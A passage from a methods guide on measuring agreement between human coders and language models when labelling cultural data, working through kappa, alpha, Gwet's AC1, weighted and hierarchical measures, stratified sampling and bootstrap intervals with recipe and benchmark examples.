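Using the assisted labels as the reference raised GPT-4's average F1 from 0.47 to 0.79, although its own labels had not changed. "Basing decisions on data", the rarest personal motive for vaccination in the unassisted labels, went from 4 excerpts to 19 in the assisted ones. The share of GPT-4's suggested labels that all five people chose also rose, from 8% to 38%, when the suggestions were already highlighted. High agreement between coders who have seen the same suggestions is therefore poor evidence of reliability. Experts might resist suggestions better than crowd workers, but the experiment did not test this.

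*WhoSaidIt* (2026) showed coders the model's output only after they had made their first judgement. The output revealed some labels they had missed. For example, they had not labelled an Italian remark that a dish "doesn't look vegetarian" as coming from a vegetarian. A project can use such corrections to improve its final dataset, but should calculate agreement from the first labels.

### 100 questions from INCLUDE-2.0

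The validation of INCLUDE-2.0 had several, but not all, of these safeguards. To check GPT-5.5's labels, Romanou and colleagues had two experts in AI sort 100 of the more than 220,000 exam questions, 25 of each regional type. The experts worked separately, used the same category definitions as the model, and could not see the model's labels.

| Comparison | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
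| Between the two people | 76% | 0.676 |
| Between a person and GPT-5.5 (average) | 79.5% | 0.727 |

These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text reports the first row as agreement between people and GPT-5.5, apparently by mistake. The 25 questions per type were presumably chosen using GPT-5.5's labels, since no other labels existed. If so, the model would match any coder on exactly 25% of questions by chance. Raw agreement of 79.5% then gives a kappa of 0.727, as in the appendix, but the first row's 76% would give 0.680, not the reported 0.676.

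The two people agreed on 76 of the 100 questions, and GPT-5.5 gave the same label on 89.5% of these (95% interval roughly 81% to 95%). The averages imply that it also matched one of them on 23 of the 24 questions they disputed, so its label differed from both people's on only nine questions. This is a good result for the model, but 100 questions are too few to show that it agrees with people more than they agree with each other.

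AI experts lack regional expertise, which matters most when they have to tell region-anchored questions from region-embedded ones, because they must judge how well English sources cover a fact. An outsider may think a Ghanaian festival is obscure because they have never heard of it, while a Ghanaian may overestimate how widely it is known. Pairing an outsider with a local would help expose both mistakes.

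The two human coders also saw only GPT-5.5's English translations, whereas GPT-5.5's prompt included the original text. The coders therefore could not notice if a translation had lost a local cue. When native speakers checked model translations of Chinese recipes for *CulturalMenuBench*, they found no outright mistranslations in 54 items, but they did find two or three lapses in each of three languages, such as a more generic name for a specific dish.

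The sample also gives little information about any one language. It included at most one question per language for each type, so no language could have more than four. Persian has 24,102 questions, over a tenth of the benchmark, but could make up at most 4% of the sample. Romanou and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-5.5's labels may be biased, particularly for languages with little online text. Finding such a bias would require many more questions from those languages, and coders who can read them.

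*The Culture Funnel* (2026) used a check of similar size, in which three native speakers labelled each of 100 prompts in languages including Hindi, Arabic and Korean. Using native speakers deals with the translation problem, but the sample still has few prompts per language.

### Random samples, stratified samples and weights

In a simple random sample, every item has the same chance of selection, so the model's accuracy in the sample directly estimates its accuracy in the whole collection. In a stratified sample, the researcher divides the collection into groups (strata), for example by region, language or the model's own labels, and draws randomly from each. *MultiSoc-4D* (2026) used a stratified sample of 500 Bengali social media posts, which people labelled under the same instructions as the models.

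Taking equal numbers from each stratum ensures that rare categories appear, but the combined result no longer describes the collection. To correct this, the researcher multiplies each stratum's result by its share of the collection and adds the products. The paper on INCLUDE-2.0 does not report agreement by type, so the figures below are invented, but they average to the real 79.5%.

| Type | Agreement in sample | Share of collection A | Share of collection B |
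|---|---|---|---|
| Region-agnostic | 96% | 50% | 10% |
| Region-conditional | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| Region-anchored | 76% | 20% | 20% |
| Region-embedded | 66% | 10% | 50% |
| **Weighted agreement** | | **85.8%** | **73.8%** |

The same 100 labels give 86% agreement when weighted to match a collection of mostly universal questions and 74% when weighted to match one about local customs. The question types are very unlikely to be equally common in the benchmark, since it has 14,065 mathematics questions but only 982 on the performing arts. Kappa also has to be recalculated from the weighted counts, because the weights change how often coders would agree by chance.

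Weighting matters even more for recall. Suppose a model labels 200 of 10,000 recipes Peruvian. A researcher checks 100 of these and 100 of the other 9,800, and finds 90 Peruvian recipes in the first group and 2 in the second. Without weighting, the model's recall is 90 out of 92, or 98%. Scaled up to the full collection, the 90 represent 180 Peruvian recipes that the model found and the 2 represent 196 that it missed, so its estimated recall is 180 out of 376, or 48%.

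Even the 48% is a rough estimate, because it depends on two recipes. Sampling error in the second group alone means recall could be anywhere from about 21% to 77%. Checking 1,000 of the unlabelled recipes and finding 20 Peruvian ones would narrow this range to between 37% and 59%. The researcher could do less checking by putting likely misses, such as recipes that mention Peruvian chillies or that another model calls Peruvian, in a separate stratum and checking a larger share of them. The researcher would still need to check a random sample of the remaining recipes, since neither method will find every Peruvian recipe.

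### How many items a rare category needs

How precisely we can measure a model's performance on a category depends on how many of the category's items are in the sample, and even a large sample may contain very few. The table shows the 95% interval for a model that finds 80% of a category's items in the sample. The last column gives the size of random sample that would contain that many of the category's items on average if the category made up 2% of the collection.

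| Items in the category | 95% interval for recall | Random sample needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49–94% | 500 |
| 25 | 61–91% | 1,250 |
| 50 | 67–89% | 2,500 |
| 100 | 71–87% | 5,000 |

About 50 items per category is a reasonable target for telling a good model from a poor one. Comparing two categories that differ by a few points would take several hundred items in each. For a category that makes up 2% of the collection, stratified sampling is usually the only practical way to reach these numbers.

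Sometimes a dataset has too few items in a category to measure a model's accuracy on it. The 200 Chinese dishes in *CulturalMenuBench* have 22 regional labels, and 15 of these cover eight dishes or fewer. Xinjiang and Hubei have one each. No sampling method can fix this, so the researcher has to collect more dishes, merge categories or report that the model is untested on the rare ones.

### Leaving out one coder at a time

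Researchers often combine several human coders' labels by majority vote, then score both the coders and the model against the result. This favours the coders, because each of them helped to set the reference. Suppose three coders and a model all answer yes-or-no questions by tossing coins. Each coder will match the majority 75% of the time, because a coder is outvoted only when both of the others disagree. The model, which has no vote, will match it 50% of the time.

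The consensus figure for INCLUDE-2.0 has the same problem in an extreme form. GPT-5.5 matched the two people's shared label on 89.5% of the questions where they agreed, but each person matches it on 100% by definition, so the 89.5% can't be meaningfully compared with a human score. The kappas of 0.676 and 0.727 are a fairer comparison because each measures agreement with a separate person.

With three or more coders, the researcher can leave the coder being scored out of the reference labels. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe label 100 recipes, and Ben and Chloe agree on 80 of them. Those 80 labels become the reference for both Ana and the model. If Ana matches 64 of them and the model matches 68, the model did slightly better than Ana. The researcher then repeats this with Ben left out and with Chloe left out, and averages the results. The Nepali study of online comments scored its speakers and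 models this way.

When one of only three coders is excluded, the researcher has to drop the items on which the other two disagree, and these are often the difficult ones. With a fourth coder, the remaining three can form a majority. Another option is to measure agreement with each remaining coder separately and take the average, which keeps every item. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) uses the same principle in a formal test of whether the model or the excluded coder better matches the remaining coders.

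*Beyond Polarization* (2026) used four people's ratings of the stance in 40 statements. For each statement, it compared each person's rating and the model's rating with the average of the other three people's ratings, giving 160 comparisons. The model was closer in 36, the person was closer in 10, and 114 were ties. Some of the model's advantage may come from avoiding extreme ratings, since moderate ratings tend to be closer to an average.

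Leaving a coder out of the reference makes the comparison fair, but the reference is still only the other coders' opinion. If two people from Beijing and one from Anhui label Anhui dishes, the person from Anhui may score worst because they are the only one who knows the food. When one coder knows an item better than the others, the researcher should check each of that coder's disagreements before treating it as an error.

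## Measuring agreement when each item has one label

Suppose a person and a model use the same codebook and independently assign one of three cuisines to each of the same 100 recipes. Each row of the table shows how the model labelled the recipes that the person assigned to one cuisine.

| Person's label | Model: Italian | Model: Indian | Model: West African | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 57 | 2 | 1 | 60 |
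| Indian | 3 | 27 | 0 | 30 |
| West African | 5 | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 65 | 30 | 5 | 100 |

The two labels match for the recipes on the diagonal, 57 + 27 + 4 = 88, so percent agreement (raw agreement) is 0.88. But the model matched only 4 of the 10 recipes that the person labelled West African, and it labelled five of the other six Italian.

### Four corrections for chance

Cohen's kappa, Scott's pi, Krippendorff's alpha and Gwet's AC1 all have the same form:

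coefficient = (*A* − *E*) / (1 − *E*)

*A* is the observed agreement and *E* is the agreement expected by chance. The coefficients differ only in how they define *E*.

Cohen's kappa calculates chance agreement as if the coders labeled independently, each using every label as often as they actually did. The person used "Italian" for 60% of recipes and the model used it for 65%, so by chance they would both choose it for 0.60 × 0.65 = 39% of recipes. Adding 0.30 × 0.30 for Indian and 0.10 × 0.05 for West African gives *E* = 0.485. Kappa is then (0.88 − 0.485)/(1 − 0.485) = 0.767.

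Scott's pi assumes that both coders use each category at the same rate, estimated by averaging their two shares. The averages here are 62.5%, 30% and 7.5%, so *E* = 0.625² + 0.30² + 0.075² = 0.486 and pi is 0.766. Pi is never higher than kappa, and a large gap between them means that the coders use some categories at very different rates. The model used "West African" half as often as the person did, but this involves so few recipes that the gap is tiny.

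Alpha is usually written as 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. For categories without an order, *D*ₑ is the probability that two labels drawn at random from all 200, without replacement, differ. There are 125 Italian, 60 Indian and 15 West African labels, so the two labels match with probability (125 × 124 + 60 × 59 + 15 × 14)/(200 × 199) = 0.484. *D*ₑ is therefore 0.516, and alpha is 1 − 0.12/0.516 = 0.768.

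Alpha differs from pi only in drawing without replacement, and the difference matters only in small samples. In an example from *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011), two coders label 10 items, and alpha is 0.095 where pi would be 0.048.

AC1 comes from Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*. Gwet assumes that coders guess on only some items and label the rest correctly, and estimates the amount of guessing from how evenly the labels are spread. If one category dominates, the formula treats guessing as rare. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* gives the version for any number of categories *K*, where π is a category's average share:

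*E* = [sum of π(1 − π) over all categories] / (*K* − 1)

For the recipes, expected chance agreement is *E* = (0.234 + 0.210 + 0.069)/2 = 0.257, about half the value used in kappa, and AC1 is 0.839. The same labels score about 0.77 on kappa and 0.84 on AC1 because the two measures define chance agreement differently.

### More coders and missing labels

Fleiss' kappa extends this approach to three or more coders. If two of three coders label a dish Korean and the third labels it Japanese, one of the three pairs of coders agrees, so the item's agreement is 1/3. *A* is the average of this agreement over all items, and *E* is calculated from each label's share of all the coders' labels combined. With two coders, Fleiss' kappa equals Scott's pi rather than Cohen's kappa.

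| Measure | Agreement expected by chance | More than two coders | Missing labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | None | Average over pairs | Use the pairs that exist |
| Cohen's kappa | Each coder keeps their own category shares | Average over pairs | Drop the item for that pair |
| Scott's pi | Both coders share the average shares | Use Fleiss' kappa | Drop the item |
| Fleiss' kappa | All coders share the average shares | Yes | Needs the same number of labels per item |
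| Krippendorff's alpha | Two labels drawn from the pool | Yes | Yes |
| Gwet's AC1 | Coders guess on some items only | Yes | Not in the 2008 formula |

A single kappa for people and a model together can't show whether the model agrees with the people as well as they agree with each other. *Measuring the State of Open Science in Transportation Using Large Language Models* (2026) applied Fleiss' kappa to the labels that two people and a model gave 96 papers. The result combines agreement across three pairs of coders, two of which include the model. Calculating a separate kappa for each pair would allow the comparison.

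Alpha can use items that only some coders labelled. *D*ₒ is then the average share of label pairs that differ on each item, weighted by the number of labels on the item. Items with only one label are excluded. In another of Krippendorff's examples, four coders give 41 of 48 possible labels to 12 items, and one item has only one label. *D*ₒ is 0.20 and *D*ₑ is 0.779, so alpha is 0.743. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007) propose alpha as the standard measure in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, and this flexibility is one of their main reasons.

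A coder who skips the hard items can raise alpha. If the codebook allows "cannot tell", the researcher should count it as a category instead of a missing label, and should report how many labels are missing.

### High agreement and low kappa

The agreement figures from *CulTrace*, summarised in the first section, show how rare labels affect kappa. The two coders labelled 100 short descriptions of a model's reasoning, then scored a second model's labels wherever they had agreed with each other.

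| Label | Agreement between people | Kappa between people | Model's accuracy where people agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culture | 92% | 0.861 | 98.9% |
| Domain | 97% | 0.930 | 97.9% |
| Answer | 96% | 0.483 | 97.9% |
| Reflection | 97% | 0.556 | 99.0% |
| Syntax | 99% | 0.000 | 90.9% |
| Junk | 94% | 0.844 | 96.8% |

The coders agreed on 97 of 100 descriptions both for Domain (whether the reasoning concerns the question's topic) and for Reflection (whether the model evaluates its own answer), but kappa is much lower for Reflection because that label was rare, while Domain was common. The figures imply that one coder marked Reflection four times and the other three times, with only two descriptions in common. They therefore disagreed on three of the five descriptions that either of them marked.

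Syntax, which covers reasoning about the format of the response, is the extreme case. One coder never used the label, and the other must have used it once. Kappa is always 0 when one coder gives every item the same label and the other does not, because the observed agreement equals the agreement expected by chance. If the first coder had also given that one description the syntax label, kappa would have been 1. Because a single label can move kappa from 0 to 1 here, the result is almost no evidence of how well the coders would agree on syntax in general.

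The model's score for Syntax is more informative. Neither person found syntax in the other 99 descriptions, and a model that never used the label would have scored 100% on them. This model scored 90.9%, so it must have marked syntax in nine of them.

The researchers describe the mean kappa of 0.613 as substantial agreement. The mean would be 0.73 without one description, Syntax. A separate kappa for each label, reported with the number of times each coder used it, is easier to interpret than an average.

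### Whether AC1 repairs the problem or hides it

Gwet gives an example in which two raters judge whether each of 125 people has some trait. They agree that 118 people have it and disagree about the other seven. Raw agreement is 94.4%, but pi is −0.029, slightly worse than chance. Gwet considers this absurd, since the raters agree about nearly everyone. If the trait is obvious and almost everyone has it, the raters' agreement isn't due to luck, and a chance correction that removes nearly all of it is too large. AC1 for the same data is 0.94.

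Several studies of language models now follow this reasoning. *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026) uses AC1 as its main measure because kappa "collapses under class imbalance". In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), kappa fell to 0 for some tasks where one annotator had used only the more common label, and the paper cites AC1 and raw agreement as evidence of strong reliability. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) interprets a similar pattern differently. Three models agreed that a rare label almost never applied, but the paper takes the low kappas to mean that the models did not agree on which items it applied to.

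*Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* (Vach and Gerke, 2023) makes the main case against AC1. With two categories, AC1's *E* is 2π(1 − π), the rate at which two independent coders who use the categories at the same rates would be expected to *disagree*. So if a category becomes rarer while raw agreement stays the same, AC1 rises and kappa falls.

AC1 can also be high when the coders' labels are unrelated. The two people in the first section who each label a random tenth of recipes "Peruvian" have a kappa of 0 but an AC1 of 0.78. In an example from Vach and Gerke, each coder answers "yes" to 90% of items, and they never both answer "no" to the same item. Kappa is −0.11, but AC1 is 0.76.

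Gwet also argues that AC1 is closer to the coders' true reliability than kappa is. Vach and Gerke reply that this result is unsurprising, because Gwet defined true reliability using the same model of guessing he used to derive AC1.

A calculation based on Gwet's setup shows that each side is partly right. Suppose two coders each have a 90% chance of labeling an item correctly, whether or not it belongs to the category, and make their mistakes independently.

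| Base rate | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Share of a coder's positive labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 0.64 | 0.64 | 90% |
| 10% | 82% | 0.39 | 0.74 | 50% |
| 2% | 82% | 0.12 | 0.77 | 16% |

The coders are equally skilled in every row, so Gwet is right that a low kappa doesn't prove they are careless. But their positive labels become much less trustworthy as the category gets rarer, even as AC1 rises. A researcher looking for a small community's dishes needs to know about that decline.

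In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), annotators answered "yes" to one question in only 11.8% of cases, with a kappa of 0.411 and an AC1 of 0.846. These figures imply raw agreement of about 88%, but also that when one annotator said "yes", a second did so only about 48% of the time.

Other adjustments can also make a rare category look better measured than it is. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts checked labels on 25 records of AI agents' work and agreed 92.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.067. The researchers preferred a version of kappa adjusted for prevalence and bias. With two categories, that measure is twice the raw agreement minus 1, so it adds no information to the 92.6%. AC1 has nearly the same weakness when one category dominates, because its *E* approaches 0 and its value approaches the raw agreement.

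*Measuring agreement among several raters* recommends checking kappa for each category. For the recipes, kappa for each cuisine against the other two is 0.77 for Italian, 0.86 for Indian and 0.50 for West African. AC1 for West African is 0.92, even though the model missed six of the ten West African dishes.

For cultural labels, AC1 is therefore a poor replacement for kappa or alpha. Reporting it alongside them does little harm, and *Counting on Consensus* (2026) notes that some studies with very uneven categories do so. If the coefficients differ widely, the first thing to check is how many items any coder placed in the rare category, since five or ten are too few to judge agreement by.

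### Thresholds

Many papers translate coefficients into words using a scale that Landis and Koch proposed for kappa in 1977.

| Kappa | Description |
|---|---|
| 0 or below | Poor |
| 0.01–0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21–0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41–0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61–0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81–1.00 | Almost perfect |

*Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* points out that Landis and Koch acknowledged these divisions were arbitrary, though they thought the scale would be a useful guide.

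Krippendorff's thresholds come from content analysis and are stricter. According to *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023), he considered labels reliable if alpha was at least 0.80, and suitable only for tentative conclusions if it was between 0.667 and 0.80. He later called 0.80 the absolute minimum and recommended 0.90. The same review finds no theoretical basis for either set of boundaries and notes that a suitable level may depend on how difficult and subjective the task is. Agreement also tends to fall when more people label each item, but this doesn't mean the labels are worse.

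The recipe table's kappa of 0.767 is "substantial" on one scale but supports only tentative conclusions on the other. Kappa also depends on base rates. For the hypothetical coders above, it falls from "substantial" to "slight" as the category becomes rarer, even though their skill doesn't change.

Applying the Landis and Koch scale to AC1 makes matters worse, because AC1 is usually higher than kappa and so tends to give the same labels a better grade. The recipe labels, for example, would move up to "almost perfect". *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013), a study of psychiatric diagnoses that Gwet co-wrote, applied the scale this way, and many researchers have done the same. Vach and Gerke advise against using the scale for AC1, as does *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*.

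An agreement threshold is most useful if the researcher chooses it before seeing the results and can justify it by how the labels will be used. For example, estimating roughly how many recipes are Italian requires less agreement than deciding which cooks to credit with a West African dish.

### Bootstrap intervals

A coefficient from 100 recipes is an estimate, and a bootstrap shows how much it could vary with a different sample. The researcher draws 100 recipes at random from the original 100, returning each one before drawing the next, so some recipes will appear several times and others not at all. Each recipe keeps both of its labels. The researcher calculates the coefficient for this new sample and repeats the process a few thousand times. The range covered by the middle 95% of these coefficients is the 95% confidence interval.

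For the recipe table, the interval for alpha runs from roughly 0.64 to 0.88, so the data are compatible both with labels Krippendorff would call unreliable and with labels he would accept. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many items, so 400 recipes with the same pattern would give about 0.71 to 0.83. By contrast, an example in the online textbook chapter *Inter-Coder Agreement* has an alpha of 0.634 and an interval from 0.618 to 0.650, which is entirely below 0.667.

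To compare two coefficients, such as human–human and human–model alpha, the researcher should repeatedly resample the items, calculate both coefficients from each resample, and find an interval for their difference. He, Leng and colleagues (2025) use this paired method in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, with 300 rounds as an example. Pairing accounts for resamples with many hard items, which tend to lower both coefficients. If the original sample is stratified, the researcher should resample within each stratum and reapply the weights.

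Bootstrapping works badly when a label is extremely rare. For Syntax in *CulTrace*, about 37% of the resamples would omit the only description that anyone marked. In those resamples, both coders would have given every item the same label, so kappa would be undefined (0 divided by 0). *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* warns that with 100 texts and few positive labels, changing one label can shift alpha a lot.

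The interval also reflects only the choice of items, though different coders might have agreed more or less. A simple check is to recompute agreement with each coder left out in turn. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, alpha for annotators' grades was 0.571 and stayed between 0.554 and 0.581 whichever annotator the researchers removed.

### Forty-six models and humanitarian interviews

*Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* applies these measures to 150 transcripts that imitate refugees answering a question about which of their needs aid had not met. Two experienced coders assigned each transcript to one of nine categories, such as food, physical safety or "inclusivity", which covers discrimination. They disagreed on 5.3% of transcripts, giving an alpha of 0.938, and a lead researcher settled those cases. In April 2026, 46 model set-ups each labelled every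 transcript seven times, and the researchers used each set-up's most common label for each transcript.

Alpha was at least 0.80 for 32 of the set-ups, between 0.67 and 0.80 for six, and below 0.67 for eight. The highest was 0.922, for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most of the intervals in the top group overlapped, so small differences in rank mean little. Near the 0.67 boundary, GPT-5.4 mini had an alpha of 0.672 and was classed as "tentative", while Gemma 4 26B had 0.664 and was classed as "unreliable". That difference of 0.008 is about the effect of a single transcript on alpha in this dataset.

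Switching on extended reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's alpha from 0.651 to 0.838, enough to move it from the bottom group to the top one.

The researchers treated invalid outputs, such as blank answers, as missing, which also affected the results. With high reasoning, o4-mini gave an invalid answer 7.2% of the time and matched the reference label 82.0% of the time, yet its alpha was 0.888. GPT-5.4 without reasoning gave no invalid answers and matched the reference 84.7% of the time, but its alpha was only 0.823. Using the most common of seven answers may explain part of this reversal, but excluding invalid outputs probably explains more. The percentages are more useful to someone who needs a label for every interview.

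Models with the same alpha could still differ in important ways. Gemini 3 Flash and o4-mini, at their best reasoning settings, both had an alpha of 0.899. On the 19 transcripts about discrimination, Gemini was right more than 91% of the time and o4-mini less than 80%. Models that did poorly on these transcripts tended to record the service that someone had been denied. If a clinic turns a woman away because of her ethnicity, the label "medical treatment" could lead an aid agency to send more medicine and leave the discrimination unaddressed. All 14 models that the researchers studied in detail also had trouble recognising needs that belonged under "other".

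These alphas may be higher than they would be for real interviews. The transcripts were in English, and Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, had generated them from outlines that specified each speaker's main need. KoboToolbox, which ran the study, offers AI-assisted coding on its platform. But the contrast between overall alpha and performance on discrimination doesn't depend on the exact scores.

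### Recall by category, accuracy and F1

The recipe table has the same problem on a smaller scale. If the person's labels are the reference, the model's results for each cuisine are:

| Cuisine | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 95% | 88% | 0.91 |
| Indian | 90% | 90% | 0.90 |
| West African | 40% | 80% | 0.53 |

Suppose the model had never used "West African" and had labelled those five recipes Italian instead. Raw agreement would fall only from 0.88 to 0.85, kappa and alpha would both be 0.69, and AC1 would be 0.80. Alpha would still be above Krippendorff's lower threshold, even though the model had found none of the ten West African dishes. Any single coefficient therefore needs to be reported with the recall for each category and the number of items behind each figure. The 40% recall for West African dishes comes from only ten dishes, and its 95% interval runs from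 17% to 69%.

Kappa, pi, alpha and AC1 are also symmetrical. If the person and the model swapped labels, none of the four would change, but the model's recall for West African dishes would rise from 40% to 80%. A symmetrical measure suits two coders when neither has a better claim to be right, but it can't show which of them missed something.

When one set of labels has more authority, such as a record of where each dish was collected or the settled judgement of several experts, accuracy and recall are more useful measures. Accuracy is the share of items that the model labels correctly, which is easy to explain to someone who will use the labels. Here it is 88%, which readers should compare with the 60% that a model would score by always answering "Italian". If the sample doesn't match the collection, accuracy and precision need the weighting described in the previous section. The model's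 total for West African dishes is half the person's, so the category totals also need correcting, as a later section explains.

F1 is better for finding a particular category because it ignores the many items that both coders leave out. It's the same whichever coder is the reference, so it can also describe how well two people agree on a rare label. For the recipes, the macro-averaged F1 is 0.78, ten points below accuracy, because of the West African dishes. The micro-average, which pools all the decisions before calculating F1, equals accuracy when every item has exactly one label, so reporting both is redundant.

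All of these measures give every mistake the same weight. Labelling a Ghanaian dish Nigerian counts as much as labelling it Italian, which is often unreasonable when categories are nested.

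## Measuring agreement on nested categories and multiple labels

Sichuan and Hunan are both Chinese cuisines, so confusing them doesn't affect a count of Chinese dishes, but confusing either with Tuscan food would. Weighted versions of kappa and alpha reflect this difference by giving partial credit for near misses.

### Partial credit for near misses

Suppose a person and a model each label the same 100 dishes.

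| Person's label | Model: Sichuan | Model: Hunan | Model: Tuscan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sichuan | 28 | 12 | 0 | 40 |
| Hunan | 12 | 18 | 0 | 30 |
| Tuscan | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 40 | 30 | 30 | 100 |

They agree on 76 dishes. Chance agreement is 0.40² + 0.30² + 0.30² = 0.34, so plain kappa is (0.76 − 0.34)/(1 − 0.34) = 0.64.

Weighted kappa needs a distance for every pair of labels, from 0 for identical labels to 1 for the most different ones. Here the distance is 0.5 between Sichuan and Hunan, and 1 between either of them and Tuscan. The coefficient is 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ, as for alpha, with each disagreement multiplied by its distance:

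1. The coders disagree on 24% of dishes, always between Sichuan and Hunan, so *D*ₒ = 0.24 × 0.5 = 0.12.
2. By chance, they would split between Sichuan and Hunan on 2 × 0.40 × 0.30 = 24% of dishes, between Sichuan and Tuscan on another 24%, and between Hunan and Tuscan on 18%. So *D*ₑ = 0.24 × 0.5 + 0.24 + 0.18 = 0.54.
3. Weighted kappa is 1 − 0.12/0.54 = 0.78.

Weighted alpha uses the same distances but draws its chance pairs from the pool of 200 labels, without replacement. That gives *D*ₑ = 0.543, and alpha is also 0.78.

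Ordered scales, such as a four-level rating of how dialectal a tweet is, have a more natural distance between ratings. *Linear* weights grow with the number of steps between two ratings. *Counting on Consensus* explains that *quadratic* weights penalise distant ratings more heavily.

### Agreement at each level

The 0.78 combines an easy task with a hard one. At country level, the person and the model agree on all 100 dishes, so kappa is 1.00. Among the 70 Chinese dishes, they agree on 46, or 65.7%. Chance agreement is (40/70)² + (30/70)² = 51.0%, so kappa is only 0.30.

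A model that recognised every Chinese dish as Chinese but couldn't tell Sichuan from Hunan could still score above Krippendorff's lower threshold of 0.667. If it chose between the two at random, in the same 4:3 ratio, its expected weighted kappa would be about 0.68.

Researchers should report agreement at each level of a nested category, along with the number of items behind each figure, because labels can be reliable by country but not by region. Such labels would be fine for comparing Chinese food with Italian food, but not for studying Hunan food. The regional figure can't include dishes that the coders placed in different countries, so the report should also state how many dishes were left out.

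The country-level figure is calculated from regional labels that the researcher merged afterwards. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for CL*, warn that merging labels is not the same as running a study with fewer categories. Coders who had to choose only between "Chinese" and "Italian" might have looked for different clues.

### Choosing the distances

The distance of 0.5 is a judgement about how similar Sichuan and Hunan food are, and the result depends heavily on it.

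| Distance between Sichuan and Hunan | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 |
| 0.25 | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 1.00 |

Any distance below about 0.44 raises the score above 0.80. A researcher who tried several distances and reported only the one with the highest score could make mediocre labels look excellent. Researchers should fix the distances before anyone sees the labels, and report them along with the unweighted kappa.

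Calculating distances from the category tree avoids setting each one by hand. *FoodTaxo* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2025) used Wu and Palmer similarity, which is calculated from the tree, to score how well a model placed foods in a taxonomy. This similarity is twice the depth of the lowest category that contains both labels, divided by the sum of the labels' own depths. In a tree with the world at depth 1, countries at 2 and regions at 3, Sichuan and Hunan have a similarity of 2 × 2/(3 + 3) = 0.67, and Sichuan and Tuscan have 0.33. Subtracting these from 1 gives distances of 0.33 and 0.67. The first distance is half the second, and weighted kappa depends only on this ratio, so it is again 0.78.

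But the distances depend on the tree's design. Adding a level for continents changes them to 0.25 and 0.75 and raises weighted kappa to 0.84, although the labels stay the same. A tree based on countries also puts the Uyghur food of Xinjiang closer to Cantonese food than to Uzbek food, even though Uyghur and Uzbek cooks share dishes such as pilaf and hand-pulled noodles.

Artstein and Poesio give an extreme example of how much the choice of distance matters. They asked people to mark the stretch of a dialogue that a word such as "that" referred to. Comparing the boundaries by their position in the whole dialogue gave an alpha of up to 0.999, because people always marked text near the word. Alpha for the ends of the same stretches was only 0.122 when positions were measured from the word itself. They conclude that the usual thresholds don't apply to weighted measures. *Measuring Annotator Agreement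 Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks* (2022) points out that a badly chosen distance can also make agreement look too low.

### Hierarchical precision and recall

If one set of labels serves as the reference, precision and recall can also give partial credit. *Evaluation Measures for Hierarchical Classification* (2013) describes the method, which expands each label to include all its broader categories before comparing the labels. "Sichuan" becomes {China, Sichuan} and "Hunan" becomes {China, Hunan}. The method normally leaves out the top category, here the whole world, because every item belongs to it.

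If the reference is Sichuan and the model answers Hunan, only the parent label, Chinese, matches. That is one of the model's two labels and one of the two reference labels, so hierarchical precision and recall are both 0.5. Answering only "Chinese" would give a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, which is a sensible score for a correct but vague answer.

The person and the model share two labels on 76 of the 100 dishes and one on the other 24. Precision and recall are both (76 × 2 + 24)/200 = 0.88. These measures don't correct for chance, and the model that guessed between Sichuan and Hunan would still score about 0.83.

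These measures also handle uneven trees poorly. *An Analysis of Hierarchical Text Classification Using Word Embeddings* (2018) cites the criticism that they penalise mistakes too heavily in categories with many ancestors. If a scheme has five levels for Chinese food and two for Nigerian food, a completely wrong label lowers recall more for a Chinese dish than for a Nigerian one.

### Comparing sets of labels

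Many dialect sentences are valid in several countries, so each coder's answer is a set of countries. Suppose one coder labels a tweet {Egypt, Sudan} and another labels it {Egypt}. Counting this as a complete disagreement would ignore that both coders chose Egypt.

*Jaccard distance* is 1 minus a fraction: the number of labels both coders used, divided by the number that at least one of them used. If the coders used two labels between them and shared one, the distance is 1 − 1/2 = 0.50.

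Passonneau (2006) introduced *MASI distance* in *Measuring Agreement on Set-valued Items (MASI) for Semantic and Pragmatic Annotation*. The measure multiplies the Jaccard overlap by 1 if the sets are identical, by 2/3 if one contains the other, by 1/3 if they overlap in any other way, and by 0 if they share nothing. It then subtracts the result from 1. For this tweet, the distance is 1 − (1/2 × 2/3) = 0.67.

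| First coder | Second coder | Jaccard distance | MASI distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt, Sudan | Egypt, Sudan | 0 | 0 |
| Egypt, Sudan | Egypt | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Egypt, Sudan | Egypt, Libya | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Egypt | Sudan | 1 | 1 |

Either distance can be used in alpha, with each set treated as a single label. Suppose the coders label three more tweets and agree on all of them, choosing {Egypt} once and {Morocco} twice. With Jaccard distance, *D*ₒ is 0.50/4 = 0.125.

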